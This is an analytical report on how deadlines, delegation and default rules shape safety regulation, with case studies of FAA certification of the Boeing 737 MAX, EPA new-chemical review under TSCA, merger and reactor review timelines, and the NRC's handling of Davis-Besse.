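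Comparing drugs approved near the deadline with others would also miss any harm that affected all drugs equally. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If reviewers had become a little less careful with every application over those years, both groups would have got worse and the gap between them would have stayed the same.

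These studies don't measure commercial pressure directly. Drug companies help negotiate the review goals, but the resulting deadlines are the same however much a drug will earn. The studies compare approvals made close to a deadline with approvals made at other times, and companies may have pushed equally hard for both. The December surges are even less connected to company pressure. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that companies timed their applications to be due in that month, and officials seem to have hurried for their own reasons.

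The closest thing to a direct test is a minor result in the 2012 study. Carpenter and colleagues examined whether the FDA is more lenient with established companies, which have dealt with it for years. Each earlier approval a company had won raised the odds of a later black-box warning on its next drug by about 3%. The result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and there was no clear effect on withdrawals. It could also mean that large companies sell more of each drug, so problems come to light sooner. A better test would check whether, among drugs at the same point in their reviews, the FDA approves those with high expected sales on weaker evidence.

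## What happens when the manufacturer's own staff do the regulator's checking?

In US aircraft certification, the manufacturer's own staff do most of the checking on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Drug companies may want a quick decision from the FDA, but they don't employ its reviewers. Flying became much safer under the FAA's arrangement, but the arrangement also let through a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

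### Certifying an airliner

A manufacturer starts by applying for a type certificate. The application date fixes which version of the safety rules the design has to meet, so the company doesn't have to start again whenever a rule changes. For a large airliner, the application is valid for five years. A company that needs longer generally has to accept a later application date and meet the rules in force on that date.

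When a manufacturer develops a new version of an old aircraft, the FAA's Changed Product Rule normally requires the parts that change to meet current standards but lets the rest keep the older ones. The FAA also allows exceptions where meeting a current standard would be impractical. The MAX was the twelfth new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a system that shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide which problem to deal with first. The FAA let Boeing leave this system out of the MAX after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive.

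The company and the FAA then agree on how the company will show that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, simulator session or flight. They also decide which findings the FAA will make itself and which it will leave to the company's delegated examiners.

Much of the evidence concerns failures. Engineers list the ways each system could fail, rate how bad each failure would be, and show that it is rare enough.

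| Rating | What the failure could do | Highest acceptable average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Make the crew's work much harder, perhaps injure someone | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Seriously injure or kill a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Destroy the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The severity rating therefore determines how much protection a system needs, and it often depends on how quickly engineers expect the pilots to react.

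After the company's own test flights, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a separate FAA group decides how much training airline pilots will need. If the design meets the rules, the FAA issues the type certificate. The company then needs a production certificate to build the aircraft under an approved quality system, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The review has no deadline, and the MAX took about five years from application to type certificate.

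### The case for delegation

US aviation regulators have delegated some of their checking for about a century. In the older system, FAA staff directly supervised individual engineers at the manufacturers. In 2009 the agency introduced Organization Designation Authorization, which gives authority to a unit inside the company. The FAA now mainly oversees how that unit works, rather than each member's engineering judgements.

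According to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people in 2021, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 47, including 25 engineers or technical project managers. That is about 60 Boeing examiners for each technical person in the office, though the FAA also has specialists and test pilots elsewhere.

Supporters of delegation say that the manufacturer knows its own design better than the regulator does, and that the government could not hire enough people to do all the work. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do it all itself. Delegation also lets the FAA's engineers concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design, provided they know which parts those are.

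The safety record is the best argument for delegation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), though otherwise critical, acknowledges that deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018. This shows that extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence for the form that delegation has taken since 2009, because most of the aircraft flying in those years had older designs, and better training, maintenance and air traffic control also saved lives. The FAA certified two large airliners, the 787 and the MAX, under the newer system and later grounded both.

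### How the 737 MAX got its certificate

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. The managers' conference room had a countdown clock, which the head of the programme called an "excitement generator". Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted a plane their pilots could fly without expensive new training, so one of Boeing's design objectives was that pilots moving from the previous 737 would not need simulator training.

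Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per MAX jet if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the House committee put the possible cost to Boeing at $200 million to nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing rejected a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might have led to simulator training.

The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated it was pointing too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A faulty reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and could make it do so again after the pilots corrected it.

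The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". This rating allowed the system to rely on one sensor. It made sense only if pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and federal guidance assumes they respond within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

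At least four delegated examiners knew about this test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing said it had not been required to share the internal documents that recorded the result.

In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". A delegated examiner agreed. This is the clearest case in the record of commercial pressure affecting what reached the regulator, because the stated reason was to avoid extra cost and scrutiny.

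In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that would also operate at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency's officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. One of the managers, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Some of the failure was therefore poor communication inside Boeing rather than a plan to deceive the FAA.

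In 2015, a delegated examiner asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, an examiner raised concerns about faulty readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues at Boeing dismissed these concerns, and the examiner did not report them to the FAA.

### What the FAA knew

FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew that the redesign had made MCAS more powerful, and Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other officials while playing down its importance. But Courthouse News reports that the agency's certification engineers, and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed, told investigators they did not know. Boeing had also failed to submit certification documents describing the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

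In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year.

The FAA depended on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing didn't include MCAS among them, so the FAA didn't focus on it. The agency's engineers fully understood the system only after the first crash. They then wrote a report concluding that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have understood how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still reviewing that report when the second plane crashed.

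Boeing and the FAA have both defended the certification by saying it complied with the rules. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) agreed that they had followed the established process. Two senior House Republicans had already made the same point in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, but added that the FAA and Boeing needed to re-examine the assumptions behind their decisions. Even the House committee's Democratic staff, who were much harsher, accepted that delegated examiners did not always break a rule by staying silent.

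This is a fair defence of many of the people involved, but not of the process. The rules require too little if a company can comply with them while its examiners keep a "catastrophic" test result to themselves.

It is harder to say whether government examiners would have caught the flaw. The FAA's own test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS and did not stop it, but they probably didn't know about the 2012 test. Someone outside Boeing who had seen that test's result would have had less reason to keep quiet.

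### How much pressure do delegated examiners feel?

Boeing surveyed its delegated examiners about pressure in November 2016, shortly before the FAA certified the MAX. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the 523 people who answered, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. About 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported undue pressure. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

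Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That is useful, but people who know how to complain may still not feel safe doing so. The survey also doesn't show whether anyone approved something they shouldn't have, which matters most for safety. "Potential undue pressure" could mean anything from an impatient email to a threat, and without earlier results or figures from another manufacturer, nobody can tell whether Boeing was unusual.

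Federal investigators found specific cases. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million, alleging that at least four managers at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina had put pressure on delegated examiners between September 2018 and May 2019. According to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure*, the alleged conduct included:

- pushing examiners to inspect a plane that was not ready for inspection
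- harassing them to work faster and threatening to replace them
- refusing to interview a well-qualified manager for a promotion after that person had reported undue pressure.

Boeing said it had investigated the allegations, disclosed them to the FAA and taken corrective action. It settled the two cases for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. This is not much more than the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on a single plane if the FAA had required simulator training, so the fine alone was unlikely to change the company's incentives.

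The inspector general also confirmed, in a passage quoted by World of Aviation, that the same engineer had sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. Such a review can fail even if nobody threatens the engineer, because most people find it hard to see the faults in something they made.

Government staff feel pressure too. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought it delegated too much, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report problems. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on the 787. Gates reports that the inspector general found a culture in the FAA's Boeing office "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules".

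In 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced even tests that the FAA ran itself. The FAA was using a simulator to measure how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, in order to decide whether the MAX could fly again. Moving the work from Boeing to the FAA would remove the conflict of interest that arises when Boeing pays the examiner, but not the pressure on the agency's own managers.

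### The 2020 law, and the deadline that Congress lifted

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. This addresses what went wrong with MCAS. The FAA must also approve each delegated examiner and assign its own advisers to supervise them. It must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates work on a critical design feature. The law allows larger fines for undue pressure and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and their suppliers.

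The FAA was slow to put some of this into practice. For instance, it missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers. The DOT OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. They are to update the Changed Product Rule and to improve procedures in the group that decides on pilot training.

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a February 2024 report by an expert panel required by law, found that Boeing had made interference harder by changing who supervised the examiners in its delegated unit. But Boeing still employed the examiners, so managers could still retaliate against them through pay or through the rankings used to decide on furloughs.

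The law also barred the FAA, after December 27, 2022, from certifying any airliner that lacked a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, which the agency had let Boeing omit from the first MAX. Boeing was still awaiting approval for the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, and would have to redesign their cockpits if it missed the deadline. David Calhoun, its chief executive at the time, said in July 2022 that the company might cancel the MAX 10.

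Congress lifted the deadline that December, in a large spending bill. Families of the crash victims and the union that represents American Airlines pilots had opposed the change. Boeing and its supporters argued that pilots who switched between MAX models would be safer if all the cockpits worked the same way. This is a serious argument, but it would also justify keeping the older system on every later version.

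In return for this concession, Congress required the whole MAX fleet to have another source of data to check the readings from the nose-angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence false alarms. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to modify the planes they already own.

The FAA also did not approve the two models quickly once the deadline was gone. In January 2024 Boeing withdrew a request for a temporary exemption for the MAX 7, whose engine anti-icing system could overheat and damage the engine housing. The FAA certified the plane on August 3, 2026, more than eight years after its first flight, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*. Boeing had planned to deliver it in 2019.

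The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on October 20, after nearly 1,000 test flights (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Boeing had 1,555 orders for the plane. *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026) expects the first deliveries in 2027. Political pressure removed a requirement that Boeing could not meet in time, but the FAA still made Boeing wait almost four more years for the MAX 10's certification.

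### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA had meanwhile taken back one part of the delegated work. It began issuing all airworthiness certificates for new MAX jets itself in November 2019, and for 787s in February 2022. In 2021 and 2022, leaders of the House and Senate committees that oversee aviation asked the inspector general to examine how well the agency supervised Boeing's factories. The inspector general's report came out in October 2024, nine months after a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight.

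DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that this oversight was not effective. The FAA had carried out more than 300 audits in three years, against a required minimum of 54, yet the same kinds of problems persisted. Its inspectors largely chose what to check based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely visited outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA could not reliably tell which it had already audited.

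The inspector general also found that Boeing was not giving the FAA enough detail about allegations of undue pressure. Some FAA managers had asked to expand the powers of Boeing's delegated unit without knowing that the agency was still investigating such allegations. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when to return the authority Boeing had lost.

In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could resume issuing the certificates for all MAX and 787 jets. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two sets of inspectors had been reaching similar findings, and that FAA staff would now have more time to look for defects earlier in production.

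Comparing the two groups was a sensible test and gave better evidence than Boeing's assurances. But Boeing's examiners knew that the FAA was watching and that the company's authority depended on the results. They may behave differently in a few years, when attention has moved elsewhere and the factory is behind schedule.

The pressure to build faster is already growing. By the summer of 2026, the FAA had raised its limit on MAX production from 38 planes a month to 47, and Boeing wants to reach 52 with the help of a new assembly line. Boeing still has to pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes from that line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

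Airworthiness checks would not have stopped MCAS, because they test whether a plane matches its approved design, and MCAS was part of that design. The reforms that address MCAS are those to design approval, including the duty to disclose automatic systems and the FAA's check on assumptions about pilots.

However, an airworthiness check should have caught another fault on the MAX. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two nose-angle sensors disagree, but it didn't work on more than 80% of the planes. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and a delegated examiner agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the faulty alert.

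## What happens when the review period runs out?

The FAA can take as long as it needs to certify an aircraft. When a review has a time limit, whether the product can go ahead once time runs out can matter as much as the length of the limit. The United States has tried both rules for new industrial chemicals. Before June 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Congress then amended the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) to make companies wait for the EPA's decision, even if it is late.

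### New chemicals before and after 2016

Under the old rule, the EPA formally ruled on the risks of only about 20% of new chemicals, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It dropped the other 80% from review and let them go to market. Freedhoff (2026) says in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* that the EPA sometimes took a quick look and felt confident that a chemical was safe, and at other times still knew too little to be sure when the 90 days ran out. Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide and later ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden.

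| | Old law | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| No decision by day 90 | Company may begin | Company must wait |
| Formal decision on risk | About 20% of chemicals | Required for all |
| Restricted or blocked by an order | About 5% of notices (fiscal years 2013–2015) | About 56% of decisions (to May 2022) |
| Decided within 90 days | No comparable figure | Usually under 10% (2017–2022) |
| Notices under review | 334 (June 2016) | 453 (May 2026) |

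The 5% comes from the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, which lists 98 consent orders for 1,883 standard notices in those three years. A consent order limits how a company may make or use a chemical. The figure understates what the old programme did, because the EPA also issued 383 rules requiring notice before anyone used a newly reviewed chemical in certain other ways. Companies also withdrew 171 notices when they expected the agency to act.

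The later figures come from *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Of 1,201 standard notices decided by May 2022, the EPA allowed 533 without restrictions and 655 with them. It blocked 13 until the company supplied more information, and banned none outright. Companies withdrew 380 notices of all kinds over the same period, and some withdrawals may effectively have been refusals.

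The share of chemicals the EPA allowed without restrictions also changed a great deal while the law stayed the same, from 12% of those it decided on in 2017 to 82% in 2019 and 42% in 2021. The people running the agency can apparently affect the outcome about as much as the default does.

### What else changed in 2016

The default was only one of several changes to the law, so the figures before and after 2016 do not isolate its effect. McLean (2025) lists a revised standard of risk and mandatory work on older chemicals among the other major changes. The EPA may no longer weigh costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and it must consider uses it can reasonably foresee as well as those the company intends. These two changes would probably have led to more restrictions even if companies could still start after 90 days.

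The work on older chemicals had its own deadlines and competed for the same staff. In an October 2020 reorganisation, about 15% of the people reviewing new chemicals moved permanently to work on older ones. Congress kept the programme's funding roughly level for six years after the amendment, although the EPA says the number of new chemicals needing a formal decision had risen about fivefold.

The backlog also began suddenly. The EPA applied the new law to the 334 submissions already under review and restarted those reviews, according to *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals* (2017). By January 2017, about 600 submissions were waiting.

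### A deadline that the EPA rarely meets

From 2017 to 2022, the EPA usually completed fewer than 10% of its standard reviews within 90 days, and in most years at least two-thirds took more than six months. Officially, it almost never missed the deadline, because companies can voluntarily suspend the 90-day period and the EPA obtained a suspension in almost every late case. It found only 22 late reviews without a suspension in those six years, and attributed them to data-entry errors.

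A company has little reason to refuse a suspension. It can't start production without a decision, and the EPA can restrict a chemical because it has too little information. Suspensions presumably also weaken the fee refund as a penalty for late decisions, since the agency doesn't count decisions delayed by a suspension as late.

The default alone does not make reviews slow. The EPA reviews new commercial microbes under the same law, and it decided 93% of those cases within 90 days in 2017 and 97% in 2021. These cases are few, and the EPA cleared nearly all of them without restrictions.

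The EPA blames most of the delay on a shortage of staff and money. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had two human health assessors, whose work is essential to these reviews. Under the old rule, such a shortage would have let more chemicals reach the market without a proper check, but under the new rule the chemicals waited. A staff shortage therefore poses more risk to safety if a product can be released when the review period runs out, and causes more delay if release requires approval.

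The shortage has since grown worse. By March 2026, the part of the EPA that administers the law had shrunk by about 40 people from roughly 360 at the end of the Biden administration, according to Freedhoff. Half of the 16 division directors in the wider chemicals and pesticides office had left their roles. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counted 135 completed cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before. It also found that the agency had decided 18 of the notices it received that year in an average of less than six months. That is a promising sign, but the average covers only the quicker cases, because the slow ones were still waiting.

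The backlog of standard notices and exemption applications fell from 584 in January 2026 to 571 in June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

### Pressure on the reviewers

When a product can't be released without a decision, people who want it released have to press for a faster or more favourable decision. In 2021 an advocacy group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, filed complaints on behalf of four EPA scientists who had assessed the hazards of new chemicals. A fifth scientist came forward as well.

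The scientists said they were encouraged to delete information about risks such as cancer and neurological harm, and that managers sometimes deleted it themselves, according to The New Lede's *EPA inspector general says agency improperly retaliated against scientists* (2024). Borst (2024) reports in *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* that senior managers called the scientists "too 'conservative'".

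In September 2024 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency had retaliated against three of the five after they expressed differing scientific opinions. The agency had also retaliated against one of the three for whistleblowing. The inspector general did not substantiate the claims of the other two.

These reports covered only retaliation and left the scientific claims for a later report. They show that disagreeing with a manager about a chemical's risks could damage a scientist's career, but not that the EPA approved an unsafe chemical as a result. The complaints concerned more than one administration. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) lists seven alleged personnel actions against one scientist, four in 2019 and 2020 and three in 2022. The earlier ones date from when the EPA was clearing most chemicals without restrictions. Pressure to soften assessments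 could explain that high clearance rate, but so could a policy change by senior officials.

### Industry's case about delay

The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group, says that 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review in May 2026 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting more than a year. In *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), it argues that companies respond by developing and making new chemicals abroad.

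In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of 19 manufacturers reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed their relations with customers, and ten said it had hurt them financially. GAO did not independently check all of these claims, and the sample is too small to represent the whole industry.

Delay can also harm health. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so a slow review keeps people exposed to the older ones. The head of the EPA's chemicals office agreed in 2022 that companies sometimes design new chemicals to replace riskier ones. Six of the 19 manufacturers said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage. Many existing chemicals never had a safety review, because the original 1976 law exempted those already in use.

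Companies filed about 630 standard notices for new chemicals a year from 2013 to 2015, but only 167 in fiscal year 2024. The trade group attributes the drop to the 2016 law and uncertainty about review times. That is plausible, but the number fell most sharply between fiscal years 2018 and 2019, from 371 to 178, just as the EPA introduced new fees. Even under the old law, companies reported starting production of only about a third of the chemicals in their notices.

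Companies also cause some of the delay. In April 2025, the EPA was waiting for a company to send information or sign an order on 136 of the 427 notices in the system. When information arrives late, the EPA often has to redo part of its assessment, which can add months. An environmental health group told GAO that more complete applications would help, and that speed was the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure a thorough review. Still, a company that sends everything on time can wait years behind others that don't.

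### Attempts to change the chemical rule

The EPA's power to collect fees under the law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to reconsider the reviews. In January, House Republicans released a draft that would make it harder for the EPA to ask for more time, according to *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026). The draft would also have the agency consider only those foreseeable uses that are "more likely than not" to happen.

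A Senate draft bill would sort chemicals into four tiers so that the EPA could spend more time on unfamiliar ones. Companies could pay EPA-accredited outside assessors to certify a chemical before submission and get a faster review, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Summary of "The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act"*. This would ease the staff shortage, but the company would be paying its own examiner, as Boeing does.

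Freedhoff supported some of the Senate's ideas for speeding up reviews, but warned that the draft left unclear what would happen at the deadline. The draft would bar the EPA from citing its own delays as grounds for an extension, even if it had lost staff through no fault of its own. The old default would return if a chemical could then go to market without a decision.

Neither draft had become law by November. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending law signed on September 2 extended EPA’s authority to collect fees. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought that Congress might still renew the fees before the session ended but would probably leave out larger changes.

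### Mergers may close unless the government acts

Merger review still works much as chemical review did before 2016. The companies may close the deal if the government does nothing during the waiting period, which is usually 30 days. If the government requests more information, the wait extends until 30 days after the companies have answered. Human drug trials may also begin if the government does nothing during its 30-day review. OpenAI has proposed a similar rule for AI, under which a company may release a model if the evaluator is late.

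The merger boom of 2021 shows what can happen when the work grows faster than the staff. Companies reported about 3,500 deals in that fiscal year, up from about 1,600 the year before, while requests for more information rose only from 48 to 65, falling from about 3% of deals to 2%. Any deal that the agencies had no time to examine could go ahead. The additional deals may have been less worrying on average, though, so this doesn't prove that the agencies missed harmful ones.

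Two features make this default less risky than it sounds. Companies can withdraw their filing and submit it again, which gives the agency another 30 days. They often prefer this to a long investigation, so here too the official time limit is partly negotiable. The government can also sue after a merger has closed. In 2021 the FTC began warning some companies that its investigation was still open and that they would be merging at their own risk. Breaking up a merged company is difficult, but a court can order it, whereas a chemical that has reached a river can't be taken back.

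### Reactors get a deadline without automatic approval

President Trump's May 2025 order tries to speed up nuclear reactor decisions by setting an 18-month limit for applications to build and operate a new reactor. It doesn't change what happens by default when the time runs out. To enforce the limit, the order calls for a cap on the hourly fees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can collect from the applicant, so a late decision would cost the regulator money, as it can at the FDA.

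The deadline then puts pressure on the agency. If it can't finish in time, it can ask for more staff, narrow its review, refuse the application or accept weaker evidence, and only some of these are good for safety. The fee cap could make it harder to get more staff, because it takes money from an agency that is already behind.

One early case suggests that much faster reviews are possible. In December 2025 the commission's staff completed their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. But it had begun a year before the order, so the deadline can't explain all of the time saved. It also covered only permission to build the reactor, and TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate it.

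There is little other evidence so far. An application that the commission accepted on the day of the order would not have been due for a decision until late November 2026, and any safety problems would take years longer to appear.

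## Do regulators halt products that are already earning money?

Regulators halt products that are earning money, sometimes within a day and sometimes only after four years. Much of the difference in timing depends on what the regulator thinks it has to prove before acting, and on whether the product stays in use during the dispute.

### Davis-Besse and the order that nobody issued

In November 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came close to ordering the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down. The warning came from four reactors at other plants, where operators found cracks in the nozzles between November 2000 and April 2001. Nozzles are the metal tubes that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. A crack along the length of a tube normally leaks long before it becomes dangerous, but if a crack goes all the way around, the pressure inside the vessel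 can shoot the tube out of the lid, and the reactor loses cooling water.

On August 3, 2001, the NRC asked the operators of all 69 US reactors of this type about their nozzles. It recommended that operators of the 12 reactors most at risk inspect the nozzles by December 31, which required shutting the reactors down. By November 1, operators of ten of the 12 had done the inspection or agreed to do it in time, according to the agency's inspector general in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). The NRC gave an eleventh reactor 19 extra days. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling stop at the end of March.

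The NRC had good reason to expect cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse. Samuel Collins, who ran the NRC's reactor office, wrote in a November 2001 memo and draft order, *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*, that the plant was one of seven reactors from the same manufacturer and that the other six all had cracked and leaking nozzles. In the plant's most recent inspection, in 2000, workers had examined only 45 of its 69 nozzles because acid deposits hid the others. The plant's licence required it to shut down if even one nozzle leaked.

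FirstEnergy told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, since the plant had to stop for refuelling a few months later anyway. It also said that a shutdown could strain the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, that inspectors would receive more radiation than during a refuelling stop, and that the inspection equipment was hard to get. One NRC engineer thought there were only two sets in the country. Some of FirstEnergy's objections reflected real public concerns as well as business ones.

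On November 21, the NRC's senior staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by December 31. About six days later, an NRC manager told the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary about the draft and asked what the company could offer instead. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and do less maintenance on its backup safety systems so that they stayed available.

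On November 28, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people wanted the order. In the second, on whether a serious accident was likely before February 16, everyone agreed that it wasn't. The NRC dropped the order. The draft had required FirstEnergy to show that the nozzles were sound, and it is much easier to keep a plant running if staff only have to judge that an accident is unlikely in the next few weeks.

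Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, 2002, and its operator found cracks in five nozzles. In early March, workers also found a cavity beside one of them. Acid from a leak had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a three-eighths-inch stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This time the NRC acted within about a week of the discovery. On March 13, it told the company that the plant could not restart without its approval (NRC, 2002). The plant stayed shut for two years.

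The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the extra weeks largely out of "a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. The NRC also seemed to want "absolute proof" of a safety problem, although its rules let it act whenever it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe. Some staff worried needlessly about having to defend an order in court. The subsidiary's president had told Collins that the plant would shut down voluntarily if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced.

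The NRC's chairman rejected nearly all of this. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing that a short delay was safe. He added that the NRC had always allowed operators to justify a later date, that the cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the cavity. He did accept that the staff, who took a year to write down their reasons, should have done so sooner. According to ENR, the inspector general's office stood by its report but denied having said that the agency sacrificed safety.

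Meserve was right that the cavity does not prove the staff misjudged the cracks. But the unanimous vote is weaker support than he suggested, because it followed a divided vote and was on a narrower question. The staff had also relied on information from FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, which admitted to federal prosecutors in January 2006 that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC in the autumn of 2001. The subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million.

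GAO later recommended that the NRC write guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down. The NRC disagreed, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

### The 737 MAX, grounded twice

The first 737 MAX crash happened on October 29, 2018, after MCAS, the plane's automatic nose-down system, acted on a faulty sensor reading. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling such a failure. In December, an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

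A second MAX crashed on March 10, 2019. The next day, the FAA told other countries that the plane could stay in service. By March 12, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded it. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review so far gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

The FAA changed its mind on March 13 because of new evidence, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. That morning, Boeing showed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, that the two planes had followed similar flight paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the second plane's wing flaps were up, and MCAS works only when they are. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said the FAA needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m. At the time of the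 second crash, airlines worldwide had 387 of the planes, including 74 at US carriers.

The FAA wanted evidence that the two 737 MAX crashes had the same cause, while other authorities acted on the resemblance alone. The other authorities were right, but they had less at stake because none of them was responsible for Boeing's certification. The FAA had also identified a risk of further crashes in its own analysis three months earlier. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, and Boeing estimated its direct costs at about $20 billion.

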